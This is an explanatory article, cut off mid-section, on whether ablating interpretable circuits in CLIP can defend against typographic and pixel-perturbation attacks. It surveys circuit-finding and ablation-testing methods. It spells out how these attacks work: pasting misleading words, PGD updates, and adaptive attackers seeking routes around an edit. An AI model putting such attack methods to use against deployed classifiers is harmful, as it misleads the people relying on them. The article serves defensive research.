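# Whether editing interpretable circuits in a neural network can defend it against adversarial attacks

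## What does it mean to defend a network by editing a circuit?

Circuit editing changes how a trained neural network behaves without retraining it. A researcher looks for the circuit, the small group of internal parts that carries out an unwanted computation, and switches those parts off while the rest of the network runs as before. Some researchers have proposed this as a defence against adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered to make a model answer wrongly. Most of their experiments use CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, which OpenAI announced in 2021. Most also target the same weakness, that a word written in a picture can make CLIP report the thing the word names.

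The standard example is a Granny Smith apple that CLIP classified as an iPod when it had a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it. It comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), in which Goh, Olah and colleagues put wrong labels on several common items and found that the classifications changed. *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library AutoGluon, repeats the test with OpenAI's own photographs and six candidate labels. The probability of "Granny Smith" falls from 99.9% without the paper to 2.4% with it, while "iPod" gets 97.6%.

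To prevent this, a user could write better labels or blur any text in the image before giving it to the model. The developer could retrain the model on mislabelled apples. Circuit editing tries to interrupt the path by which the word on the paper reaches the answer, without changing the image, the labels or the learned weights. Whether such a path exists depends on how the model arrives at its answer.

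### How CLIP classifies an image

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network trained together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each network turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. For each batch of 32,768 pairs, training adjusts both networks so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of the other captions in the batch. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

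To classify an image, the user writes out the possible answers, often in a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text network turns each one into a vector. If $v$ is the vector of image $x$ and $t_k$ the vector of label $k$, the probability of label $k$ is

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(s\,\cos(v, t_k)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s\,\cos(v, t_j)\big)}$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor that the model learns in training and that Radford and colleagues capped at 100. This factor makes modest differences look decisive. If $s$ sits at its cap, the apple's odds of forty to one for "iPod" over "Granny Smith" correspond to a gap in cosine similarity of less than 0.04. The bare apple's odds, about 800 to one the other way, correspond to a gap of about 0.07. The piece of paper therefore shifted the balance by roughly 0.1, and a defence that undid a little over a third of that shift would bring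 the right answer back.

The procedure selects the listed caption that best fits the picture, which need not be the one that names the main object. For this reason, Rohin Shah cautioned in the Alignment Newsletter against saying that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. He later reported that better-worded labels make such errors much rarer. Training also rewarded the use of text, because web captions often repeat the words visible in an image. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* attributes the bias towards text to this repetition. The bias can help when the text is accurate, and a model that ignores text loses that evidence. In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten stickers with the correct class name onto the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

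### The parts of an image network

A neural network computes in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as input. CLIP's image network is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and the two designs have different parts that one can switch off.

Each layer of a convolutional network slides a set of small filters over the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly its pattern occurs at each place in the image. The literature on circuits often calls a channel a neuron or a unit. Early channels detect edges and curves, and later ones detect whole objects. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes an example that other researchers had worked out by hand in the image classifier InceptionV1. One neuron responds to cars, and its largest incoming weights come from three neurons in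 the previous layer that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which begins by cutting an image into squares. An image 224 pixels on a side gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a patch token, and adds one more vector, the class token, that corresponds to no part of the image. The class token starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers. Its final value serves as the image representation.

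Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to one across all the tokens, and returns the weighted sum of their transformed vectors. The Base model has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total, and the Large model has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384.

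Neither block overwrites what it receives. Leaving out a normalisation step, and writing $Z^{l-1}$ for the table of all token vectors after layer $l-1$, layer $l$ computes

$$\hat{Z}^{l} = \mathrm{Attention}^{l}(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l}) + \hat{Z}^{l}$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Only attention heads move information from one position to another. In the apple example, the word on the paper occupies a limited number of patches, so it can affect the class token only through these heads.

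Because every block adds to the total, the final representation is a sum in which each head has its own term. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used that sum in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* to find out which parts matter. They replaced the direct contributions of all the MLP blocks with their averages over many images. The accuracy of a Large model on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Averaging out the early attention layers also changed little, and most of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers. Some heads in those layers have recognisable specialities. The descriptions that best account for one head's output are "A photo with the letter V" and the same phrase with F, D, T and X. The method counts only direct contributions, so it misses how an early head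 alters what later heads receive.

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) derives a similar sum for the convolutional versions of CLIP, which end in a single attention layer that combines all positions into one vector. Each term in this sum corresponds to a neuron paired with an attention head.

### Two families of attack

In a pixel-perturbation attack the attacker may change every pixel, but each one only slightly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the attacker's freedom as a set $S$ of allowed changes. Usually $S$ contains every change $\delta$ that moves no colour value by more than a small bound $\varepsilon$. Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a network with weights $\theta$, the attacker wants to make the loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the network's answer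 is, as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

The attacker cannot solve this directly and approaches the maximum in steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value increases the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by the same small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then keeps each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead. The resulting image usually looks unchanged to a person. Computing the gradient requires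 access to the network's weights, but an attacker without them can try images that fooled a similar network.

A typographic attack needs no gradient. The attacker chooses a word and its position, size, lettering and number of repetitions, then adds it to the photograph digitally or to the object before anyone takes the picture. No bound $\varepsilon$ limits the change, and anyone can see it. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, which announced the discovery, describes the attack as requiring "no more technology than pen and paper".

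Goh and colleagues measured how often the attack works by pasting text at eight fixed positions onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing roughly 7 to 8% of the pixels. The word "trash" made the model answer "waste container" in 95.4% of cases, "shark" made it answer "great white shark" in 62.2%, and a string of dollar signs made it answer "piggy bank" in 36.4%. These attack success rates count only the answer the attacker wanted. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), which tests 579 words, also reports an untargeted rate that counts any wrong answer. Handwriting on a real object may affect a model differently from pasted text. To compare the two, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SCAM, which has photographs of real attacks, the same photographs with the text removed, and versions with digital text put back in.

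A defence against one family of attacks can leave a model open to the other. Even a model that had lost all ability to read could still be attacked through an image's pixels. Fort ran a pixel attack on images that already carried a sticker with the correct class name, on which CLIP made no mistakes. The attack easily changed CLIP's answer, typically within 100 gradient steps, and the changes to the image were very hard to see. With the same budget, the attack often failed when it could alter only the sticker's pixels. This suggests that the original attack did more than garble the word, though the sticker's small area may partly explain the failures.

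### Editing compared with retraining

Adversarial training, the classic defence against pixel perturbations, builds the attack into the training objective. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In practice, training repeatedly attacks the examples with PGD and adjusts the weights to classify the attacked versions correctly. Any weight may change. If the inner maximum really is small for an image, no allowed change to that image fools the network. Earlier defences against typographic attacks also relied on learning. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) lists fine-tuning the model, learning a projection of its output and learning an extra token for the text prompt.

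A circuit edit leaves every learned weight as it was. Definitions of a circuit vary somewhat. For Rajaram and colleagues it is a part of the network's computational graph that builds an intermediate representation from input features, which then affects the output. For Hufe and colleagues it is simply a set of attention heads. What these have in common is a small subset of a network's components, or of the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation such as recognising cars or reading text. Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting its output to zero or by substituting an uninformative value such as its average over many images. In Dyslexify, the heads in a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ stop writing to the class token:

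$$\mathcal{H}_{i,\ell,\mathrm{cls}} \leftarrow 0 \quad \text{for all } \mathcal{H}_{i,\ell} \in \mathcal{C}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_{i,\ell,\mathrm{cls}}$ is what head $i$ of layer $\ell$ adds to the class token. The same heads still update the patch tokens. Because the method computes no gradients, it runs on consumer hardware even for models with more than a billion parameters. Switching the heads back on undoes the edit.

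This kind of edit had already worked on a problem that didn't involve an attacker. Waterbirds is a set of composite photographs in which the background, land or water, usually matches the kind of bird but sometimes doesn't. Gandelsman and colleagues removed the attention heads associated with the background, and accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 48% to 73%.

An edit can only remove computation from a network, though, whereas adversarial training can teach the network to use evidence that survives the attack. An ablation works only if that evidence is already there and the remaining components use it. This seems reasonable to expect for the apple, because the same model recognises the fruit almost perfectly when the paper is absent.

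### Four premises

The argument for circuit editing as a defence needs four premises, which the sections that follow test:

1. The attack works through components that a researcher can identify.
2. The researcher can separate those components from the ones that the task needs.
3. Removing them costs little.
4. The attacker has no other route to the same error.

There is some reason to expect typographic attacks to work through identifiable components. Reading is a distinct skill, its results have to pass through attention heads to reach the class token, and at least one head seems to specialise in letters. There is no comparable reason to expect this of pixel perturbations. PGD follows the gradient of the whole network and will shift a thousand components slightly if that raises the loss. A compact circuit might still account for most of the damage, but only experiments can show whether it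 does.

Separating the components is harder than the letters head suggests. In the last convolutional layer of CLIP, Goh and colleagues found neurons that respond to a subject in almost any form. One responds to piggy banks, dollar signs and the word "cheap". Switching it off would weaken both the attack and the recognition of real piggy banks, so an edit has to act earlier, before word and picture merge, or find components that carry only text. Of 50 neurons they sampled from that layer, 18% responded to several unrelated things. Heads have a similar problem. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* argues that each head encodes several concepts because CLIP has few heads for the number of concepts it learns. However, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) credits Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau with showing in 2022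 that visual and written content are separable in CLIP, although they did not locate the units responsible.

How much the edit harms a model depends on what the model is for. A model that sorts photographs of skin lesions has little use for words in the image, but one that handles scanned documents or shop signs needs to read them. The usual measure of harm is clean accuracy, the accuracy on images that nobody has attacked. It may hardly change on photographs without text, even if the edit has made the model much worse at reading.

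The edit would be a defence only if attacks had no other route through the network. Otherwise, it would only repair the errors somebody happened to collect. Researchers choose a circuit by looking at attacks they already have, but an attacker can use different ones. Text might reach the class token through heads outside the circuit, or bypass the class token altogether in larger systems that use the patch tokens. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the edit, can search for these routes. A single successful attack shows that another route exists, while failed attacks, however many, are evidence against one only to the extent that the attackers tried to find it.

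## How is a circuit found in a vision model?

Researchers usually test automatic circuit-finding methods on the car circuit in InceptionV1, because it was found by hand and they can compare a method's output with it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) began with single channels. To learn what a channel responds to, they generated an image that excites it as strongly as possible and collected the photographs that excite it most. Then they examined the weights between channels in neighbouring layers.

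In a convolutional network, the connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, five by five in one example. Activity at a given position in the earlier channel excites the later channel if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The weights showed that the car channel in layer mixed4c responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

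### Why hand analysis does not scale

Olah and colleagues report spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and still thought they had understood only a small part of a single model. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the circuit behind ten curve-detecting neurons has about 50,000 parameters. Some of the CLIP models that people want to defend have more than a billion parameters.

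Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, question why a diagram should show three connections into the car channel and ignore all the others. The diagram also leaves unexplained how earlier layers detect a wheel. A large weight is a weak reason to include a connection, because weights are the same for every image, and a large weight from a channel that does not respond to cars contributes nothing to recognising them. Hamblin and colleagues compared ways of scoring connections on 60 channels in each of several convolutional networks. They kept only the highest-scoring connections and compared each channel's responses to 2,000 images before and after. Choosing connections by gradient-based scores preserved the responses better than choosing them by weight size. In one favourable case in AlexNet, an older image classifier, 13 of the 12,864 connections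 leading to a channel were enough to produce closely matching responses.

The car circuit also becomes harder to follow after mixed4c, because the next layer has no comparable car channel and spreads the car signal over several channels that mostly seem to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They suspect that it lets a network store more features than it has channels, with little loss as long as features that share channels, such as cars and dogs, rarely appear together. A channel that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic. If a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can read each one off the weights separately.

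### Cross-Layer Attribution

Rajaram and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called Cross-Layer Attribution. The researcher supplies example images of a concept, chooses a run of successive layers and sets $k$, the number of channels to keep in each layer. For an image $x$, the algorithm scores the link from channel $m$ in one layer to channel $n$ in the next:

$$A_{m,n}(x) = |a_m(x)| \cdot \frac{\partial \lVert b_n(x) \rVert_2}{\partial a_m(x)}$$

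Here $a_m$ is the activation of channel $m$, and $b_n$ is channel $n$'s response map. The norm $\lVert b_n \rVert_2$ is a single number giving the map's overall size. The first factor measures how active $m$ is on this image, and the gradient measures how much $n$ would respond to a slight increase in $m$.

Suppose that, on a photograph of a car, one channel has an activation of 2.0 and a gradient of 0.1 towards the car channel, so it scores 0.2. Another has an activation of only 0.5 but a gradient of 1.2, so it scores 0.6 and ranks higher. A ranking by activation alone would put the first channel higher, even though it might respond to asphalt, which appears in many photographs of cars but has little effect on the car channel. Rajaram and colleagues found that the two rankings select largely different channels in practice.

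For a positive activation, the product estimates how much setting $m$ to zero would reduce the response of $n$. The estimate assumes that the response changes linearly with $m$, and it can be wrong when it doesn't. For example, a channel whose effect has levelled off has a gradient near zero, and so a low score, even if removing it would change the response a lot. The formula also gives a negative score to a channel that suppresses the next one, which makes the algorithm unlikely to keep it. But suppression can be part of how a detector works. Hamblin and colleagues found a circle detector in AlexNet with separate groups of connections that inhibit its response to square corners.

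The algorithm averages the scores over all the example images, which gives one table for each pair of neighbouring layers. It then selects channels from these tables:

1. In the first layer, keep the $k$ channels with the largest total score towards the whole next layer.
2. In each later layer, keep the $k$ channels with the largest total score from the channels already kept in the layer before.
3. Work back from the second-to-last layer to the first, choosing again in each layer the $k$ channels with the largest total score towards those kept in the layer after it. Then go forward again as in step 2.
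4. Repeat step 3 until the set stops changing.

The backward sweep corrects the rough selection made in step 1. For example, suppose an edge detector scores 0.1 towards each of twenty channels in the next layer, 2.0 in total, while a wheel detector scores 0.9 towards the car channel and almost nothing towards the others. Step 1 picks the edge detector because its total is higher. Once the car channel is the only one kept in the next layer, only scores towards that channel count, so the wheel detector, at 0.9, replaces the edge detector, at 0.1.

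Rajaram and colleagues searched for the car circuit using 100 photographs, 25 each of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and kept five channels in each of three layers. These 15 channels included all four from the hand-found circuit. The other eleven also responded to cars. They may be parts that the hand analysis missed, but the algorithm would have returned five channels per layer however many the concept needed. Rajaram and colleagues name this fixed shape as the method's main limitation. The exact number of channels per layer, $k$, seems to matter less. When they recomputed circuits at neighbouring sizes, such as 50 and 55 channels per layer, the shared channels made up at least 85% of the channels found in either circuit. For those two sizes, the figure would be 91% if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

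The algorithm also returns a single circuit for whatever the example images have in common. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) introduces a method for separating the concepts within one image. The method starts from channels that are unusually active on the image, sets each to zero and records which channels in the next layer weaken. It follows a link only if the two channels also tend to respond to the same photographs. For a picture of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. A breakdown like this is more useful than one merged circuit for removing the writing from a scene while keeping the objects, provided that writing gets its own circuit.

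### Selecting connections with Vi-CD

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, select connections instead of channels. Their method, Vi-CD, adapts a search procedure from language models to vision transformers. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are the image input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the final class scores. An edge runs from one node to any later node that reads its output from the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can change what a head sends to one later block without changing what it sends to the others.

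The search needs pairs of images. For the class "zebra", one image shows a zebra and the other is the same photograph with the zebra removed and the gap filled in to match the surroundings. Żukowska and colleagues took such pairs from an existing dataset and used 128 correctly classified images per class.

They then apply activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. If $x$ is the zebra image, $\tilde{x}$ its painted-over partner and $r_u$ what node $u$ adds to the residual stream, node $v$ receives

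$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u \to v} \Big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \Big)$$

The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Edges in the circuit carry the values the model computed from the zebra, and all other edges carry the values it computed from the empty scene. This disrupts the model less than setting the other edges to zero, because later nodes still receive plausible values.

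The algorithm starts with every edge in the circuit. It patches one edge at a time and measures how much this changes the class's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability. If the change is below a threshold, the edge stays patched for the rest of the search. Otherwise the algorithm restores it. Żukowska and colleagues set the threshold for each class so that the final circuit kept more than 80% of the model's performance.

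What the circuit contains depends on the choice of partner image. An edge that carries only information about the grass behind the zebra has almost the same value in both images, so patching it barely changes the answer and the search drops it. To find the path of a typographic attack, Żukowska and colleagues used an image with a misleading word in place of the zebra image, and the same picture without the word as its partner. The search then keeps the edges through which the word changes the answer.

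Patching every edge takes a lot of compute, because each test requires running the network again. A Base model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 possible edges from one head to a head in a later layer. Żukowska and colleagues therefore gave each attention block a single shared input node. All heads in the block receive the same patched input, though each still sends its own output. This reduces the number of edges to 792, but the circuit can then show only which head sent information to a layer, not which head in that layer used it.

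Gradient-based shortcuts avoid most of the reruns and are faster. But in tests by Żukowska and colleagues, they needed circuits about ten times larger than Vi-CD's to reach comparable accuracy.

### When one component does several jobs

For a defence, the important difference between these methods is what happens when a component carries both the attack and something useful. Suppose an attention head adds this vector to the class token:

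$$r = \alpha\, d_{\text{text}} + \beta\, d_{\text{fruit}}$$

The direction $d_{\text{text}}$ represents the word on a piece of paper, and $d_{\text{fruit}}$ represents the apple behind it. Switching off the head removes both terms for every later layer. Cutting one of its edges removes both terms for only one later block. To remove the text everywhere but keep the fruit, one has to find $d_{\text{text}}$ and subtract only that.

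Selecting connections can be enough to separate the two functions when they depend on different connections. Hamblin and colleagues studied a channel in AlexNet that responds to the faces of terriers and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Using only images of terriers, they found a set of connections that preserved the response to terriers and lost much of the response to cylinders. Using only images of cylinders, they found the reverse. The two sets relied on the same basic filters in the first layer and diverged after it. As a control, they split the mixed images at random into two halves, and the sets of connections found from each half were nearly the same. So the channel combined two separate computations, and editing its incoming connections could remove one of them.

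Vi-CD may not separate features as well as this suggests. The connections in Hamblin and colleagues' experiment run between single channels, whereas each edge in Vi-CD carries the whole output of a head or an MLP block. If a head passes information about both text and fruit to the same later block, no choice of edges can separate the two.

Learned features address this problem directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that takes an activation vector $x$ and rewrites it as a combination of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

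$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

TopK sets all but the largest few entries of $z$ to zero. Each remaining entry gives the strength of one feature, and training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Olah and colleagues had already allowed a circuit's nodes to be directions instead of single neurons. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) attributes the limited success of hand-found circuits in later layers to polysemantic neurons, and uses learned features as nodes instead of neurons.

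Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained such autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers, one of them CLIP. They and 16 outside participants judged the features easier to interpret than raw neurons. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit in an ordinary ImageNet classifier begins with features for the colour green, adds round shapes in layer 6 and round fruits in layer 8, and reaches a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. In CLIP, circuits of features scored 82.3% for faithfulness, compared with 32.4% for circuits of neurons. Faithfulness measures how much of its performance the model keeps when only the circuit is left working. The comparison did not include whole attention heads, which most of the defences switch off.

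The autoencoder that produces these features never reconstructs the activation exactly. The part it misses enters the circuit as an unexplained error term, which an attack could work through. In the autoencoders that Kim and colleagues selected, this error accounts for up to 15% of the variance. Their circuits also average each feature over all image positions and skip the attention blocks, so they do not show which attention head moved information about the word on the paper to the class token.

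The number of nodes also grows, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) calls direct intervention prohibitive for this reason. That is a fair objection to patching thousands of features one by one, but a feature can still be edited once it has been found. Kim and colleagues used gradients to estimate the importance of features in a few seconds per image. They then removed features that the classifier wrongly relied on, such as graffiti as a sign of a freight car. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, and the model became better at telling real members of a class from images that contained only the misleading feature.

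### How much the examples decide

All of these methods depend on the images the researcher supplies. Żukowska and colleagues searched for each class circuit 20 times, using a different sample of 128 images each time. Two circuits for the same class typically overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the number of edges they shared divided by the total number of distinct edges in the two circuits. For circuits of equal size, 0.6 means that a quarter of the edges in each are missing from the other. Larger samples gave more consistent circuits, and edges that start from attention heads were the least stable.

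They interpret the variation as real redundancy, in which several partly overlapping sets of connections can perform the same function. Such redundancy would make the search results unstable. If two edges carry the same information, the one that the algorithm tests first looks dispensable, and after its removal the other looks essential. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods for language models. These methods return one circuit per task, and so assume that the model has only one mechanism for each task.

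Another possibility is that the search picks up accidents of the sample. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, favour this explanation and offer a remedy that works with any search method. They delete images at random, run the search on what remains and repeat this many times. Let $p_u$ be the probability that the search selects component $u$. If $p_u$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the component is in the circuit, and if $1 - p_u$ exceeds $\tau$, it is out. In all other cases the method makes no decision and leaves the component out of the final circuit. When each image has probability $p_{\text{del}}$ of deletion, these decisions provably stay the same, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, under any

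$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the set of images, whether additions, removals or replacements. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, for example, $r$ is 5. In a circuit for African crocodiles, the procedure kept a channel that responds to teeth and left out one that responds to birds.

Leaving out unstable components should help if they are accidents like the bird channel, but it could weaken a defence if they are redundant routes. Suppose a word can reach the class token through either of two heads, and the search finds one head on half of the samples and the other on the rest. Each head has a $p_u$ of about 0.5, so the certified circuit contains neither, even though a defender would need to remove both to block the word.

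## How do researchers test whether a circuit matters?

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, sufficient if the behaviour survives on the circuit alone, and specific if removing it changes little else. For example, when either of two attention heads can carry a word to the class token, each is sufficient for a typographic attack but neither is necessary. Saying that either head "causes" the attack hides this difference.

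A defence needs a circuit that is necessary for the attack and specific to it, but the circuit doesn't have to be sufficient for the attack. Suppose an attack works only if two attention heads both pass on a particular word. Neither head is sufficient alone, but removing either one stops the attack. Many search methods look for sufficient circuits. Vi-CD, for example, keeps the edges that together preserve the model's answer. Such a circuit shows a defender where to look, but the defender still has to remove it and measure the effect.

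*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, warns that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to establish because many behaviours use several redundant pathways. A few edges can also be necessary for a task even when the circuit sufficient for it is large, which would help a defender by keeping the edit small. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sufficient circuits were often large, but that patching only the 20 highest-ranked edges cut faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models tested. However, faithfulness would also collapse if those edges carried something the models need for every task, and only tests on other tasks can rule that out.

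### What each intervention shows

Researchers test whether a circuit is necessary for a behavior by ablating it, and whether it is sufficient by ablating everything else. To measure specificity, they run the model with the circuit ablated on unrelated inputs. The simplest ablation sets activations to zero, but zeros that the model would not normally produce can themselves cause it to fail. This can make a circuit look more necessary or less sufficient than it is.

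Activation patching instead uses values from a real input. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, distinguish two directions of patching. In the apple example, copying a head's output from the run on the bare apple into the run on the apple with the "iPod" paper tests whether the attack depends on that head. Doing the reverse tests whether the head can produce the answer "iPod" by itself.

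The result can depend on what replaces the signals from connections outside the circuit. *FlyHack* (2026) examines network models of a fly's visual system and looks for small sets of connections that reproduce a model's response to moving patterns on at least six of eight clips. With all other connections set to zero, a greedy search found no such set of up to 60 connections in any of ten models. Adding connections in order of their individual effects took a median of 320 of the 604 connections. When the researchers instead replaced the other connections' signals with their averages for the same clip, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only 3 of those sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The averages carried information about the clip, so the small sets were not reproducing the response on their own.

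Neither setting components to zero nor replacing them with their averages is reliably better. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) checked whether circuits in small image classifiers stayed faithful when the components outside them took any value from a continuous range of plausible ones. Depending on the dataset, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeroing passed, compared with 33% to 63% of those found with averages.

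Damaging any part of a network may disturb a behaviour, so researchers also use a random control, in which they remove an equally large random set of components and compare the effects. Żukowska and colleagues used such a control on a benchmark that inserts danger-related words into image captions. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, wrongly ranked such a caption among its top matches for 11.68% of images. Weakening the weapon-related signal along the edges of its "assault rifle" circuit reduced the rate to 5.15%. The same treatment of random edges reduced it to 9.09%. That is about 40% of the improvement, and without the control it would have looked like evidence for the circuit.

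For a fair comparison, the random heads also have to come from the same layers as the circuit. CLIP's last few attention layers have most of the direct effect, so a circuit made of late heads would easily have a larger effect than random heads drawn from the whole network, even if the circuit had nothing to do with text.

### When a circuit outperforms the model

Researchers usually report sufficiency as a faithfulness score. Kim and colleagues define it as

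$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is a performance measure, $G$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\emptyset$ the empty circuit. If the full model has an accuracy of 80%, the empty circuit 10% and the circuit 66%, the score is 56/70, or 0.8.

The score can exceed 1. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes circuits for AlexNet's 1,000 categories. At its best size, the median circuit reached 188% of the unpruned network's score on the researchers' accuracy measure, with 13.3% of the connections left. Kim and colleagues cap such values at 1 because they want circuits that reflect what the model does.

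The certified circuits of Anani and colleagues show the same effect. The researchers zeroed every channel outside a class's circuit and measured accuracy only on images of that class. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, the full ResNet-101 classified 7% of the images correctly, and the certified circuits classified 94% correctly. The improvement may come partly from certification removing misleading features, but a circuit that assigned every image to its own class would also score 100% on this test. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing each circuit on images of other classes.

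### Edge pruning and circuit pruning

Rajaram and colleagues remove the circuits found by Cross-Layer Attribution with two interventions. Both start by running the network normally on the image and storing its activations, which the researchers call clean.

Edge pruning cuts the connections between a circuit's first two layers. It sets the circuit's first-layer channels to zero and computes the second layer from the result. It then restores the clean values of all second-layer channels outside the circuit, so that only the circuit's second-layer channels lose input from the zeroed channels. The rest of the network runs normally.

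In each layer that the circuit covers, circuit pruning sets the circuit's channels to zero and restores all other channels to their clean values.

A toy network makes the difference visible. It has two channels in each of three layers. Channels $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ form the circuit, and $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$ lie outside it. On some image $A_1 = 2$ and $B_1 = 1$, and the later channels are

$$A_2 = 2A_1 + B_1, \quad B_2 = A_1 + B_1, \quad A_3 = A_2 + B_2, \quad B_3 = A_2 + 2B_2$$

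| Intervention | $A_1, B_1$ | $A_2, B_2$ | $A_3, B_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1 | 5, 3 | 8, 11 |
| Edge pruning | 0, 1 | 1, 3 | 4, 7 |
| Circuit pruning | 0, 1 | 0, 3 | 0, 11 |
| Zeroing $A_3$ only | 2, 1 | 5, 3 | 0, 11 |
| Zeroing all three $A$ channels, restoring nothing | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

Circuit pruning and zeroing $A_3$ alone produce the same values in layer 3, and this doesn't depend on the particular numbers used. Circuit pruning leaves the last treated layer with zeros in the circuit's channels and clean values everywhere else. Zeroing only the circuit's channels in that layer gives the same result, because the earlier layers are unchanged. If all later layers take input only from the last treated layer, both methods give the same output, so the zeroing in earlier layers has no effect on it.

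Circuit pruning is not equivalent to zeroing only the last treated layer if a connection bypasses that layer. For example, if $A_2$ also fed the output directly, it would send the output 0 under circuit pruning but 5 if the researcher zeroed only $A_3$.

Without such a bypass, successfully pruning a circuit shows only that the channels in its last layer matter. The algorithm used the rest of the circuit only to help choose those channels. A count of pruned connections will also include many whose removal changed nothing.

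Restoring the clean values limits side effects, but it also preserves what the channels outside the circuit have already received from it. In the toy network, 5 of the 11 units in $B_3$ come directly from $A_2$, and they remain after circuit pruning. If the $A$ channels carried information about the word on the paper, some of that information would still reach the output through $B_3$.

### The CatFish experiment

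Measuring specificity requires knowing which concepts a network uses, which nobody knows when the images are ordinary photographs. Rajaram and colleagues therefore built CatFish, a dataset whose classes are pairs of known concepts. They chose ten ImageNet classes as the concepts: tabby cat, tench (a fish), sports car, hotpot, shopping cart, petri dish, pajama, loafer, joystick and guillotine. They used 20 of the 45 possible pairs as classes, such as "tabby-pajama" and "sportscar-loafer". Each concept appears in two to five classes.

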